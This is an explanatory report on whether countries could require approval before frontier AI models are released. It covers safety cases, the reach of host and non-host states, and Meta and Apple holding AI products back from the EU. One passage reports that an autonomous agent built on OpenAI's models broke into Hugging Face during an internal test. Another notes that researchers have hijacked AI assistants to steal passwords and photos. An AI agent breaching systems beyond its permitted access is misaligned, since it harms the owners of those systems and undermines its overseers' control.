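# Which countries could require approval before a frontier AI model is released?

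## What does it mean to require approval before an AI model is released?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models of their day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A small number of companies train them, mostly American or Chinese, and usually the company alone decides when a model is safe enough to release. Politicians in several countries now want a public authority to have a say first. The strictest version of that idea is pre-approval, a legal rule that a company may not release a model until the authority approves it.

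Requiring approval is difficult because a developer in San Francisco that dislikes a condition set by the UK or the EU can launch its model elsewhere. Some people therefore conclude that only the United States and China could ever make release conditional on approval. Whether they are right depends largely on what "release" and "approval" mean.

### Models, weights and release

An AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program that uses them does useful things with text, code or images. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

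Definitions of "frontier" differ. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey from an international body based in Beijing, defines the term by capability and sets no threshold for computing power. Legislators tend to want a threshold that a court can measure. Utah's failed AI bill and the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US House of Representatives, both set it at 10^26 operations (individual steps of arithmetic) in training, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

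A developer can offer a finished model through an app, or through a programming interface (API) that lets other companies build it into their own products. In both cases the weights stay on servers the developer controls, so the developer can switch the model off for one customer, one country or everybody. The developer can also publish the weights, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can download and run and nobody can switch off.

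A company can use a model internally without releasing it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal test, with a model OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A rule that applies only at release would not have covered that test. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, treats weak controls on training and internal use as a separate gap in the law.

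### Four degrees of control

Governments can ask for much less than approval, and mostly they do.

The mildest laws only require companies to disclose information. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and makes large developers publish a safety framework (their own plan for finding and limiting catastrophic risks) and report critical incidents. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that because the companies hold most of the expertise, the law leaves them to choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three state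 laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. None of these requirements makes a company wait before releasing a model.

Notification goes a step further by requiring the developer to send the authority information before launch, after which the developer may go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which developers give a full safety argument to a regulator that cannot penalise them or restrict the launch. The regulator gets practice at reading such documents, and the legislature can add enforcement powers later if evidence shows they are needed.

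Under a power to withdraw, a developer can release a model without prior approval, but the authority can order changes or a shutdown afterwards. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). In the United States, the pending AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers a system offered to others only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Read literally, that threshold excludes a brand-new model, so the bill could not be used to require approval before release.

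Under a pre-approval requirement, a developer cannot release a model until an authority approves it, whereas under weaker arrangements the release can go ahead unless the authority blocks it.

People confuse some powers to block a release with approval requirements because the two look similar. In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was circulating a draft bill that would let the US government block a model's release or use. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, the government could do so only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for the order. A judge might well act before the model is released, but the government would have to identify the danger and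 make the case for blocking it, and the company would not need anyone's approval to go ahead.

Take an imaginary model, Heron, which a California company plans to launch on a Tuesday as an app and through an API.

| Degree of control | What the company must do before Tuesday | If the authority has not replied by Tuesday | If the authority finds a danger on Thursday |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publication | Post its safety framework and its test results for Heron | Heron launches | It can check whether the company kept to its own framework |
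| Notification | Send the authority a file on Heron | Heron launches | It has the file, but no power to stop Heron |
| Power to withdraw | Keep a working way to switch Heron off | Heron launches | It orders the company to fix Heron or take it down |
| Pre-approval | Submit its evidence, probably months earlier, and get a yes | Heron does not launch | It suspends the approval, if the law allows that |

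Suppose the company instead publishes Heron's weights on Tuesday. By Thursday there are copies on machines all over the world, and ordering the company to withdraw the model recalls none of them. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the committee heard evidence that some models cannot reliably be recalled once people have copied them widely. For open-weight models, then, only controls applied before release work reliably.

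### What the company would hand in

The document most often proposed for this purpose is a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A developer is supposed to keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

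Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketch one for a made-up model with a trillion parameters. The scope describes the model, its safeguards and who can use it, which in this example is anyone with a free online account. It also sets when the case expires. The case allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the model and build tools around it, and for some further training, but the developer must write a new case if changes exceed those limits. The objective is to keep the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, because it falls short of a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence consists of test results, reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave,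 and a forecast of how much later improvements could increase its capabilities.

A regulator reviewing a safety case starts by assuming the system is unsafe and looks for flaws in the developer's argument that it is safe. The regulator checks whether the list of dangerous capabilities is complete and whether the tests revealed what the model can do. A safety case covers a particular kind of release, so a regulator could approve a model for use through an API but refuse to let the same model be released for download. Buhl and colleagues point out that in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, the regulator must approve the safety case before granting a licence to build or operate.

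The one-in-ten-million figure shows how hard this would be for AI, because no feasible set of tests can directly measure a probability that small. Nearly all the confidence has to come from the argument that the model lacks the ability. Once a model plainly has the ability, the developer must instead show that its safeguards hold or that the model will not misuse it. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably for much more dangerous systems. They also report criticism from other industries that safety cases give false assurance. They report little empirical evidence either way, though practitioners mostly think safety cases work.

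OpenAI is similarly cautious. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), but treats a true safety case as an aspiration. A government that demanded a safety case tomorrow would probably get something well short of a nuclear safety case, and would have to decide whether that was good enough.

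### Where the law stands in December 2026

No jurisdiction appears to require developers to have an approved safety case before releasing a frontier model. An obscure licensing rule may exist somewhere, but it is fairly clear that the jurisdictions that matter most have no such requirement.

Britain has no frontier AI statute. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, sees models before release only when developers agree. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of a power to restrict or halt deployment as one of ten gaps. It wants a new regulator that could delay or prohibit deployment, and compulsory, independently scrutinised safety assessments before high-risk systems go live. If developers had to wait for the result, the assessments would amount to pre-approval. The government has not gone that far. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*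 sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's four proposed guardrails, which include openness about risks and independent checks on developers but no approval step.

In the United States, Congress is considering several AI bills but has passed none into law. A Senate draft would let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The official summary of the FRONTIER Act covers risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports but no approval step, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November, but their plans for AI are still unclear, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for binding rules on frontier developers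 but expects divided government to make their timing and scope uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). President Trump has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as reported in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

The EU's powers, described above, do not include a general requirement to wait for approval before releasing a model. China requires providers of many public generative AI services to file with the authorities. A separate section discusses how close this comes to requiring approval.

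The World Internet Conference rated 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public evidence up to 31 August 2026. It found relatively stable arrangements for "risk mitigation, permission constraints, and deployment control capacity" in five countries, the joint lowest score of any indicator. That indicator covers much more than approval, so the result does not show that five countries require anything like approval before release.

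### Who can reach the developer

A host state can enforce its law directly against a developer's headquarters, key staff and model weights before release. Its courts can give orders to the executives who decide on a launch, and its police can enter the developer's offices as a last resort. In a non-host state, people buy or use the model, but the state has no direct power over the headquarters, key staff or weights. It may be able to fine a local subsidiary or forbid local sales.

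By this test, the two important host states in late 2026 are the United States and China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have their headquarters in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax have theirs in China. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says that firms from these two countries develop most of the most advanced models, open and closed, and that these firms are outside the UK's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind has its main offices in London, so British law applies to many of its researchers, though not to its parent company in California. Mistral, which has trailed the leading developers, is based in France.

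The claim that only host states could require approval can therefore mean two quite different things.

Requiring approval can mean no more than keeping unapproved models out of a country's own market. Any state with working courts can ban the company from offering Heron to its residents without a licence, and enforce the ban against whatever the company has in the country, such as an office, a bank account or paying customers. Some residents will get around the ban by using software that disguises their location, or by downloading the weights if they are public, but the company could not openly do business there.

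Requiring approval can also mean blocking a model's release everywhere until the state approves it, which only some countries could do. To do this, a state needs power over the people and machines behind the launch, wherever the customers are. The United States has done something close to this. Export restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and access returned on 1 July, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. But a state has this power only over its own developers, so an American refusal would stop Heron but not DeepSeek.

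Even without any such hold, a non-host state might delay a launch worldwide if the company found it easier to wait for that state's decision than to launch in some countries and not others. Whether a company would wait or skip the country depends largely on how much the market is worth to it.

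## How can a country influence a company based elsewhere?

A country can decide what a developer may sell to its residents, even if the developer is based elsewhere. If those sales are worth more to the developer than meeting the country's conditions would cost, the developer will normally accept the conditions, which gives the country leverage over what the developer does.

This influence sometimes extends well beyond the country's own market. *The Brussels Effect* (2012), by Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford, describes how EU rules spread around the world without treaties or threats. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules everywhere because running two versions of a product is more trouble than it is worth, and de jure when other governments copy the rules into their own law. The de facto effect matters more for pre-approval, because a developer that had to wait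 for a decision from Brussels or London might delay the release everywhere else too.

### Bradford's five conditions

In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford says that for its rules to spread this way, a country needs a large market, regulators who can write and enforce rules, and the political will to make those rules stricter than anyone else's. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move abroad, such as consumers. The company must also find it impossible or unprofitable to sell one version in the strict market and another elsewhere, which Bradford calls non-divisibility. If only non-divisibility is missing, the company follows the rules in the strict market and changes nothing elsewhere.

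The influence of a country with strict rules over a foreign company depends on how much the company sells there compared with everywhere else, and how easily it could find other buyers. Bradford cites an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It influenced Japanese and Korean manufacturers, who sold many cars in Europe, but had little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost none there.

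Frontier developers are more like the Japanese and Korean carmakers. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI and estimated that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market. They based this on three rough figures. Europe accounted for about 20% of AI spending in 2021, the European Commission assumed 22% by analogy with software, and the EU produced 15% of world GDP. All three predate ChatGPT, so they are only a loose guide to what a frontier developer earns in Europe now.

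A developer may also be able to replace lost sales more easily than a carmaker. If it is short of chips and has customers waiting elsewhere, it can serve them with the computing power Europeans would have used, so leaving Europe would cost it less than its European revenue.

A country needs **regulatory capacity**, meaning its authority must understand what companies send it and be able to punish those that ignore it. Bradford argues that only jurisdictions able to shut companies out of their markets can force them to adjust, and that few jurisdictions outside the United States and the EU have the institutions to regulate globally.

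Even the EU's enforcement record is mixed. Siegmann and Anderljung count 990 fines and penalties under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, by the end of 2021, including a €746 million fine against Amazon. They also cite a finding that 98% of major cases referred to Ireland, where several large technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved. For frontier models, the scarcest resource may be people who can judge a safety case. Britain already employs some of them at its AI Security Institute.

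**Strict rules.** The first jurisdiction to require pre-approval would meet this condition easily, because it would have the strictest rule on that point. Finding the political will is harder. Bradford attributes European strictness partly to the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone can quantify the risk. But Charles Mok, a research scholar at Stanford University, reports in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) that people in European industry and government, especially in France and Germany, think the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, already burdens start-ups too heavily.

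A country has more influence over a foreign company when the company's customers are unlikely to move away. Few people will emigrate to use a better AI model. Money and research laboratories move more easily, so a country that does not host the company should regulate the sale of a model and not its training. Siegmann and Anderljung expect that research would leave the EU if the law covered it directly. Business customers are somewhere in between, since a multinational bank that could not use a new model in Frankfurt might do the work in New York.

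A country can influence a foreign company when the company's products cannot be split by market. The clearest example is a global merger, which, as Bradford explains in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), two companies cannot complete in some countries and not in others. If they do enough business in the EU, the Commission can stop the merger everywhere, even if both companies are American. Bradford adds that a company may follow one standard for technical reasons, such as when it cannot easily separate its handling of European data from the rest, or for economic reasons, mainly the savings from producing one version on a large scale.

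Unlike a merger, a hosted AI model can be launched country by country, because the developer can use customers' internet addresses to tell roughly where they are. Siegmann and Anderljung expect such a check, done in good faith, to cost little and satisfy the law, though they wrote before the EU had settled the details.

Published weights are harder to keep out of a country that has not approved the model. Some people there will get the model despite the ban, and the developer still has no reason to wait for approval.

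### What a company would do about a three-month review

Siegmann and Anderljung divide a company's response to a strict rule into two decisions. The company first decides whether the market is still worth serving. If it is, the company then decides whether to sell the compliant product in other countries too or offer a separate version there. Selling the compliant product abroad adds the running costs of compliance, while a separate version adds the costs of maintaining two products and meeting other countries' rules. The company will choose the option that earns more after these costs.

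The same reasoning applies to launch dates. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section, is ready to launch. The numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Heron will earn 100 a month worldwide for 12 months, until a better model replaces it, and 20 of that 100 comes from one market. That market's government now requires pre-approval, which takes three months and a file that costs 30 to prepare. The developer cannot start the review early, and it never recovers sales lost while waiting.

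The developer's cheapest option by far is to launch Heron on time elsewhere and three months late in the market with the rule. That would cost 90, with 60 in lost sales and 30 for the file. Holding Heron back everywhere until the review ends would cost 330, with 300 in lost worldwide sales over three months and the same 30 for the file. Skipping the market altogether would cost 240, because the developer would lose 20 a month for 12 months.

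| Invented case | Hold back the launch everywhere | Launch late in the one market | Skip the market | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market earns 20 a month, Heron sells for 12 months | 330 | 90 | 240 | Launch late there |
| Market earns 2 a month, Heron sells for 12 months | 330 | 36 | 24 | Skip it |
| Market earns 20 a month, Heron sells for 4 months | 330 | 90 | 80 | Skip it |
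| Host state bars release everywhere until approval | 330 | Not possible | 1,200, because Heron sells nowhere | Comply |

If a small market earns the developer only 2 a month, launching late costs 6 in lost sales plus 30 for the file, whereas skipping the market costs 24, so the developer would skip it. In general, the developer will go through the review if sales in the months that remain afterwards exceed the cost of the file. With nine months remaining, the market has to be worth more than about 3.3 a month. Ten countries worth 2 a month each could together exceed that threshold if they all accepted the same file and reviewed it at the same time.

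Fast progress in AI, like a small market, can lead a developer to skip a country. If a better model replaces Heron after four months, a three-month review leaves one month of sales, worth 20, which doesn't cover the 30 spent on the application file. The developer skips the market, though it would have waited for approval if the model had lasted a year. A regulator that wants developers to apply therefore has good reason to work quickly and to let them reuse most of a file for the next model.

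If a non-host state requires approval, holding Heron back everywhere costs the developer 240 more than launching late in that one market, because it also gives up three months of the 80 a month it earns elsewhere. Waiting everywhere would make sense only if staggering the launch cost more than 240 in some other way, such as by confusing customers. If the market with the rule supplied 90 of the 100, the gap would be only 30 and the developer might well wait, but no non-host market is likely to supply that much.

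A host state that can bar Heron's release everywhere takes away the developer's option of staggering the launch. Complying then costs the developer 330, and refusing costs 1,200. The developer would still comply if an 11-month review raised the cost of complying to 1,130, but it would presumably spend heavily on lobbying against the law.

So a non-host state's approval rule mostly delays its own users, who get Heron three months after everyone else or not at all. That may be worth it if the review catches something that would have harmed them. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote in 2022 that suppliers facing higher costs might delay or avoid launching in the EU and start with other markets. Meta, Apple and other companies have since held products back from Europe, for reasons discussed in the next section.

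The example leaves out some factors that would help the regulator. A developer could shorten the delay by submitting its file shortly before the model was finished. It might also already do much of the testing for its own purposes, which would reduce the cost of preparing the file. Neither factor would give the developer a reason to hold back the launch in other countries.

### Safeguards are harder to split than launch dates

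An authority might approve a model only if the developer changes it. Whether those changes spread to other countries depends on how deep into the model they go.

Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "forking" for splitting a product into two versions. Forking late in development is cheap. Tesla, for example, used a software update to limit its driver assistance system in Europe and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A developer can just as easily show a notice that users are talking to a chatbot in only one country. Forking early is expensive because the developer has to change the data or the training. It may have to train a second model, and then test and maintain both.

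Safeguards on frontier models differ in how easily a developer can limit them to certain countries. A filter that screens a model's answers is a separate program, so the developer can run it for some countries and not for others. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, so a developer that wanted a less cautious version elsewhere would have to keep a second set of weights and test it separately. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, it would have to repeat the whole training run to offer other countries a version trained with that material. Few companies would pay for that.

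Suppose, to continue the invented example, that the authority publishes its conditions well before Heron is finished, and one is that Heron must refuse a class of dangerous chemistry questions. Training it to refuse these will irritate some customers elsewhere and cost the developer 1 a month in sales, or 12 over the year. Maintaining a second version without the safeguard would cost 25, so the developer gives everyone the safer Heron. But if the authority would accept a filter that runs only in its own market and costs 2, the developer will use the filter and leave Heron unchanged elsewhere.

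A non-host state that wants to change models worldwide should therefore set conditions that developers can only meet early in training, and announce them in time for developers to do so. If a condition emerges only during the review, Heron will already have launched elsewhere, and the obvious response will be to modify a separate copy for that country. However, a regulator that only cares about its own residents ought to prefer a cheap filter applied only in its country, provided it works.

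Siegmann and Anderljung thought a de facto effect was likely for some foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products. They thought this depended partly on whether compliance required changes in pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training. How far later adjustments and filters would be enough was, they said, largely an empirical question. Much of developers' safety work now consists of such adjustments and filters. This weakens the case for a strong effect but doesn't eliminate it, because each extra version still needs its own tests.

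Concern for reputation also discourages developers from offering a less safe version abroad. Bradford observes that some companies cannot risk signaling to customers elsewhere that they matter less than Europeans. If a regulator has publicly called a model unsafe without a certain safeguard, it becomes awkward to sell the model elsewhere without it. Developers are also discouraged because they cannot confine what they learn to one country. If tests for a European file show that Heron can help someone build a weapon, the staff in California will know too, and if the tests began early enough, they may know before the American launch.

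### Has the Brussels Effect reached AI?

The GDPR is the usual precedent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a study in which 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere, as the GDPR requires for Europeans. They predicted that parts of the AI Act would have a similar effect outside the EU, particularly its rules on risk management, record-keeping and robustness. They were most confident about products such as medical devices, which companies tend to design once for the whole world.

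In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler expected the EU's rules to have less influence on AI sold elsewhere. A manufacturer saves money by running one production line to one standard, but software is easier to vary between markets. He expected a strong effect on AI inside regulated products and on international platforms such as LinkedIn, whose algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users. But he thought a company building hiring software for separate clients would probably follow the EU's rules only for its EU clients, especially where the rules require costly human oversight.

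A frontier model does not fit fully into either group. Like LinkedIn, it is one system serving users worldwide, but it does not need to connect those users to each other, so the developer can leave out a country without making the product worse for everyone else. Engler's reasoning suggests that a country's rules would have a weak effect on launch dates and a stronger one on features built deep into the model. His analysis and that of Siegmann and Anderljung both cover a draft of the AI Act and predate the final rules for general-purpose models.

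Mok thinks the Brussels Effect is weaker for AI than it was for e-commerce and social media. He describes it as passive because it depends on foreign companies wanting access to the single market enough to follow its rules. Meanwhile, the United States and China compete through subsidies and export controls, and many countries want their own AI models, trained on their own languages. His essay contains no measurements, and he accepts that the size of the European market matters as much for AI as it did before. His argument casts more doubt on Europe's political position than on a company's commercial reasons for following European rules.

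The de jure effect has been modest so far. Anda Bologa of the Center for European Policy Analysis found that few countries had copied the AI Act. Peru had passed two similar laws, Canada and Brazil were still working on similar bills, and Norway was adopting the Act itself. South Korea had borrowed the Act's language about risk but left out its heavy pre-launch checks. Korean fines were capped at about €21,000, while EU fines could reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Bologa reports that scholars have offered several explanations, including that the Act is complicated and that Europe moved before international talks had produced a common approach.

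*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the AI Act as having an impact abroad similar to the GDPR's. It also reports critics' concern that European rules may not suit developing countries with different social norms and less capacity to enforce them.

Each country that copies a pre-approval rule adds to the sales a company would lose by not complying. But such copying is weak evidence on whether companies voluntarily apply the EU's rules worldwide, and hardly anyone seems to have measured that for frontier models. The optimistic predictions from 2022 have not been confirmed. A strong effect on launch dates looks doubtful, while an effect on safeguards is plausible but unproven.

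### When is a threat to exclude a model credible?

The example so far has assumed that the government will definitely keep Heron out until approving it. A developer may doubt this, because keeping Heron out also hurts the country.

Suppose Heron would be worth 40 a month to the country's users beyond what they pay for it. They would lose 120 from a three-month wait and 480 from a year without Heron. If they could use an approved rival worth 35 a month instead, those losses would fall to 15 and 60. A government could tolerate the smaller losses for a long time, but the larger ones would soon lead banks and software companies to ask ministers why only their foreign competitors had Heron.

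The threat is therefore most credible when there is a good substitute, which could be a rival's model or the developer's own previous one. It is least credible when one model is far ahead of the rest, or when every frontier developer refuses to apply for approval, which is conceivable because there are so few of them. Siegmann and Anderljung note that companies in a concentrated market find it easier to settle on the same response to a rule. They count this in favour of the Brussels Effect because the companies might all decide to comply worldwide, but the companies might also all withhold their models from the country.

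As a country's businesses come to depend on a developer's AI, the developer would lose more revenue by leaving, and the government would do more damage to its own economy by excluding the developer. The developer's home government may also retaliate, for example with tariffs. Bradford argued in 2014 that foreign governments had only a limited ability to restrain EU regulation with sanctions. This may be less true for frontier AI, which the US and Chinese governments both treat as a strategic industry.

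Pre-approval has an advantage here over the power to withdraw a model. Before Heron launches, nobody in the country relies on it, so refusing permission disrupts nothing. A year after launch, an order to switch it off could disrupt hospitals and payment systems, and an official would have to sign that order knowing it would anger many people.

The government must also gain something from excluding a model. Keeping Heron out protects residents directly if the danger is that it gives its users bad medical advice. It does much less if the danger is that someone uses Heron to attack a power grid or design a pathogen, because the attacker can use it from another country. Knowing this, the developer may expect the government to give in. A threat of exclusion is therefore weakest against some of the catastrophic risks that make people want pre-approval, unless it leads the developer to build a safeguard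 into the version it sells everywhere.

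## What have Meta, Apple and others held back from Europe?

Meta and Apple have launched AI products in much of the world while keeping them out of the European Union. Meta refused to license its image-reading models to European developers, and Apple left AI features off European iPhones in 2024 and again in 2026. Meta's dispute was about data protection law and Apple's was about competition law, and neither company was waiting for a regulator to approve a model's safety. Both cases are still useful evidence on pre-approval because each company had to choose between meeting a demanding European rule, offering Europeans less, and staying out.

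### Meta's multimodal models

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would soon release a multimodal Llama model, one that handles images, audio or video as well as text, but not in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". According to Axios' *Scoop*, Meta wanted to know how it could train models on European customers' data and still comply with the GDPR. Its objection had nothing to do with the AI Act, which the EU was still finalising.

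That dispute had begun two months earlier, in May, when Meta announced that in June it would start training future models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta said it had briefed regulators months before the announcement and received very little feedback, and had sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications offering a way to opt out. It then had to pause the training, and a couple of weeks later data protection regulators from across the region sent it dozens of questions.

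The GDPR requires companies to have a legal ground for using personal data, but it predates large language models, and nobody had settled how it applied to training them. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data without asking first if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Privacy campaigners replied that Meta needed each user's consent. Most people ignore notices about how their data is used, so Meta would get most of the posts if users had to opt out, but very few if they had to opt in. If Meta was wrong about the law, it could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

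Meta released the first Llama models that could read images in September 2024, as part of Llama 3.2. It published the weights, but its terms did not allow people living in the EU, or companies with their main place of business there, to use these multimodal models. The terms made an exception for end users of products that contained the models. A Korean company could therefore build Llama's image reading into an app and offer it in Spain, while a Spanish company could not build the same app. In July, Axios had reported that foreign companies might also be unable to offer such products in Europe.

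A Spanish developer could still have found and run a copy of the weights. But a business that wants investors or large customers is unlikely to build its product on a model it has no right to use, so the licence probably deterred most of the companies it was aimed at.

Meta still offered the larger text-only Llama model of July 2024 to customers and companies in the EU. It also planned to launch the multimodal model in Britain, which kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. A Meta representative told Axios that European regulators were taking much longer than regulators elsewhere to interpret existing law.

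In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Judith Arnal, an economist at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, treats this as the prime example of a wider problem. She argues that the GDPR's implementation, not the regulation itself, is holding back innovation. Britain decided quickly that Meta could train its model. In the EU, a complicated system of national authorities produced contradictory interpretations of the same text, and companies halted projects while they waited.

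In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that developers could in principle rely on legitimate interests to train on personal data, depending on the circumstances. Meta began training on Europeans' public posts in May 2025. It had launched its chatbot, Meta AI, in the EU that March, at first only for text, and soon let EU owners of its Ray-Ban glasses ask the chatbot about what they were looking at.

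Meta released the first two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, according to *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026). Its terms again excluded the EU. Because both models were multimodal, the exclusion covered the whole release and left European developers without even a text-only version.

### Apple Intelligence

Apple announced its first delay in June 2024, when it said that EU customers would not get Apple Intelligence that year because of the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for iPhones, iPads and Macs that can, for example, rewrite a message or summarise notifications.

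The DMA is a competition law for "gatekeepers", companies that run platforms other businesses can hardly avoid. Among other things, a gatekeeper must let competitors' products use the same operating system features that its own products use, which the law calls interoperability. For instance, if Apple's assistant can read what is on the screen, Apple may have to let a rival assistant read it too. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. It has applied the DMA to the iPhone and iPad operating systems but not to the Mac's.

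Apple said that opening its system this way could put users' privacy and security at risk. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, took the announcement as an admission that the new features would shut out competitors.

Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024. European Mac owners could use it at the same time if they set their computers to American English. It reached European iPhones and iPads about five months later, in the spring of 2025, with the iOS 18.4 update.

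### Siri AI

Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, connects that episode with a larger dispute that began on 8 June 2026. Apple had just presented Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its voice assistant that can use personal information and carry out tasks inside apps. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple announced that the assistant would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU when it launched everywhere else. Apple Watches in the EU would also lack it, because the watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Macs and the Vision Pro headset would get it. Developers in the EU would be unable to test Siri AI features in their iPhone apps, which puts them at a disadvantage even with customers in America.

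Apple says the Commission would require it to give any AI assistant nearly unlimited access to a user's device as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. A rival assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases, open files and operate other apps. Apple points out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

Apple proposed a go-between called Trusted System Agent. Other assistants would send their requests through it and get the same capabilities as Siri AI, with extra protections. Apple also offered to launch Siri AI in the EU straight away and phase in the go-between over 18 months. The Commission accepted neither proposal.

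The Commission denies that it is blocking anything. According to InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026), its spokesman Ricardo Cardoso said that nothing in the DMA prevents Apple from bringing new products to the EU, and that Apple had not developed interoperability solutions that complied with the law. Pplware's *Não está fácil! Apple e UE já se reuniram 250 vezes* reports the Commission's official position that Apple alone decided not to offer Siri AI, and that the rules are meant to let other providers compete with Apple's own services.

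The two accounts can be reconciled. Apple may launch Siri AI in the EU at any time if it gives competitors equivalent access, but it is unwilling to do so on the Commission's terms. The 18-month timetable probably failed for the same reason. Siri AI would have had the iPhone's deeper functions largely to itself for up to 18 months, which would concern a competition regulator because many users would have settled on it by then. Apple's security worry is reasonable, but it also applies to some extent to Siri AI, which needs the same kind of access to people's messages and apps.

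In the dispute over Siri AI, Apple is warning about the dangers of AI agents, while the European Commission is pressing for more of them to have access. In a dispute over pre-approval, the regulator would presumably want more caution and the company would want to go faster. Whatever the Commission decides about Siri AI, it will not have judged whether the underlying model is safe.

Both sides have since become more polite. In June Apple accused regulators of refusing to engage constructively. On 30 June Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, held a video call that they described as constructive, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the autumn Apple's only comment, in the small print of a product announcement, was that it was working constructively with the EU to find a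 way forward, according to mobiFlip's *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*. Apple also said there that it would not sell its new HomeView, a tablet with a built-in speaker, in the EU.

By early November there was still no agreement, and Apple had released test versions of iOS 27.3 that let app developers connect their apps to Siri AI. The German report *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* explains that this does not resolve the dispute, because it brings other companies' apps into Apple's assistant but gives other assistants no access to the iPhone. Mac owners in the EU had been using Siri AI since September. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* offers the optimistic guess that Siri AI will reach European iPhones in spring 2027. That guess is little better than rumour, since it rests on a remark someone overheard at an Apple event and on Apple's recent settlement with the EU over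 alternative app stores. In December 2026 Siri AI still appears to be missing from iPhones and iPads in the EU, with no launch date.

### How often do companies hold models back?

Famous disputes are a poor guide to how often companies hold models back from Europe, because models that arrive on time rarely make the news. The best count comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Britain. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares when each became available in the United States, the EU and Britain.

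Of the releases studied, 11% came late to the EU or never came, compared with 7% for Britain. Delay is measured from the American launch, so a model released in every country at once, six months after the company finished it, would not count as delayed.

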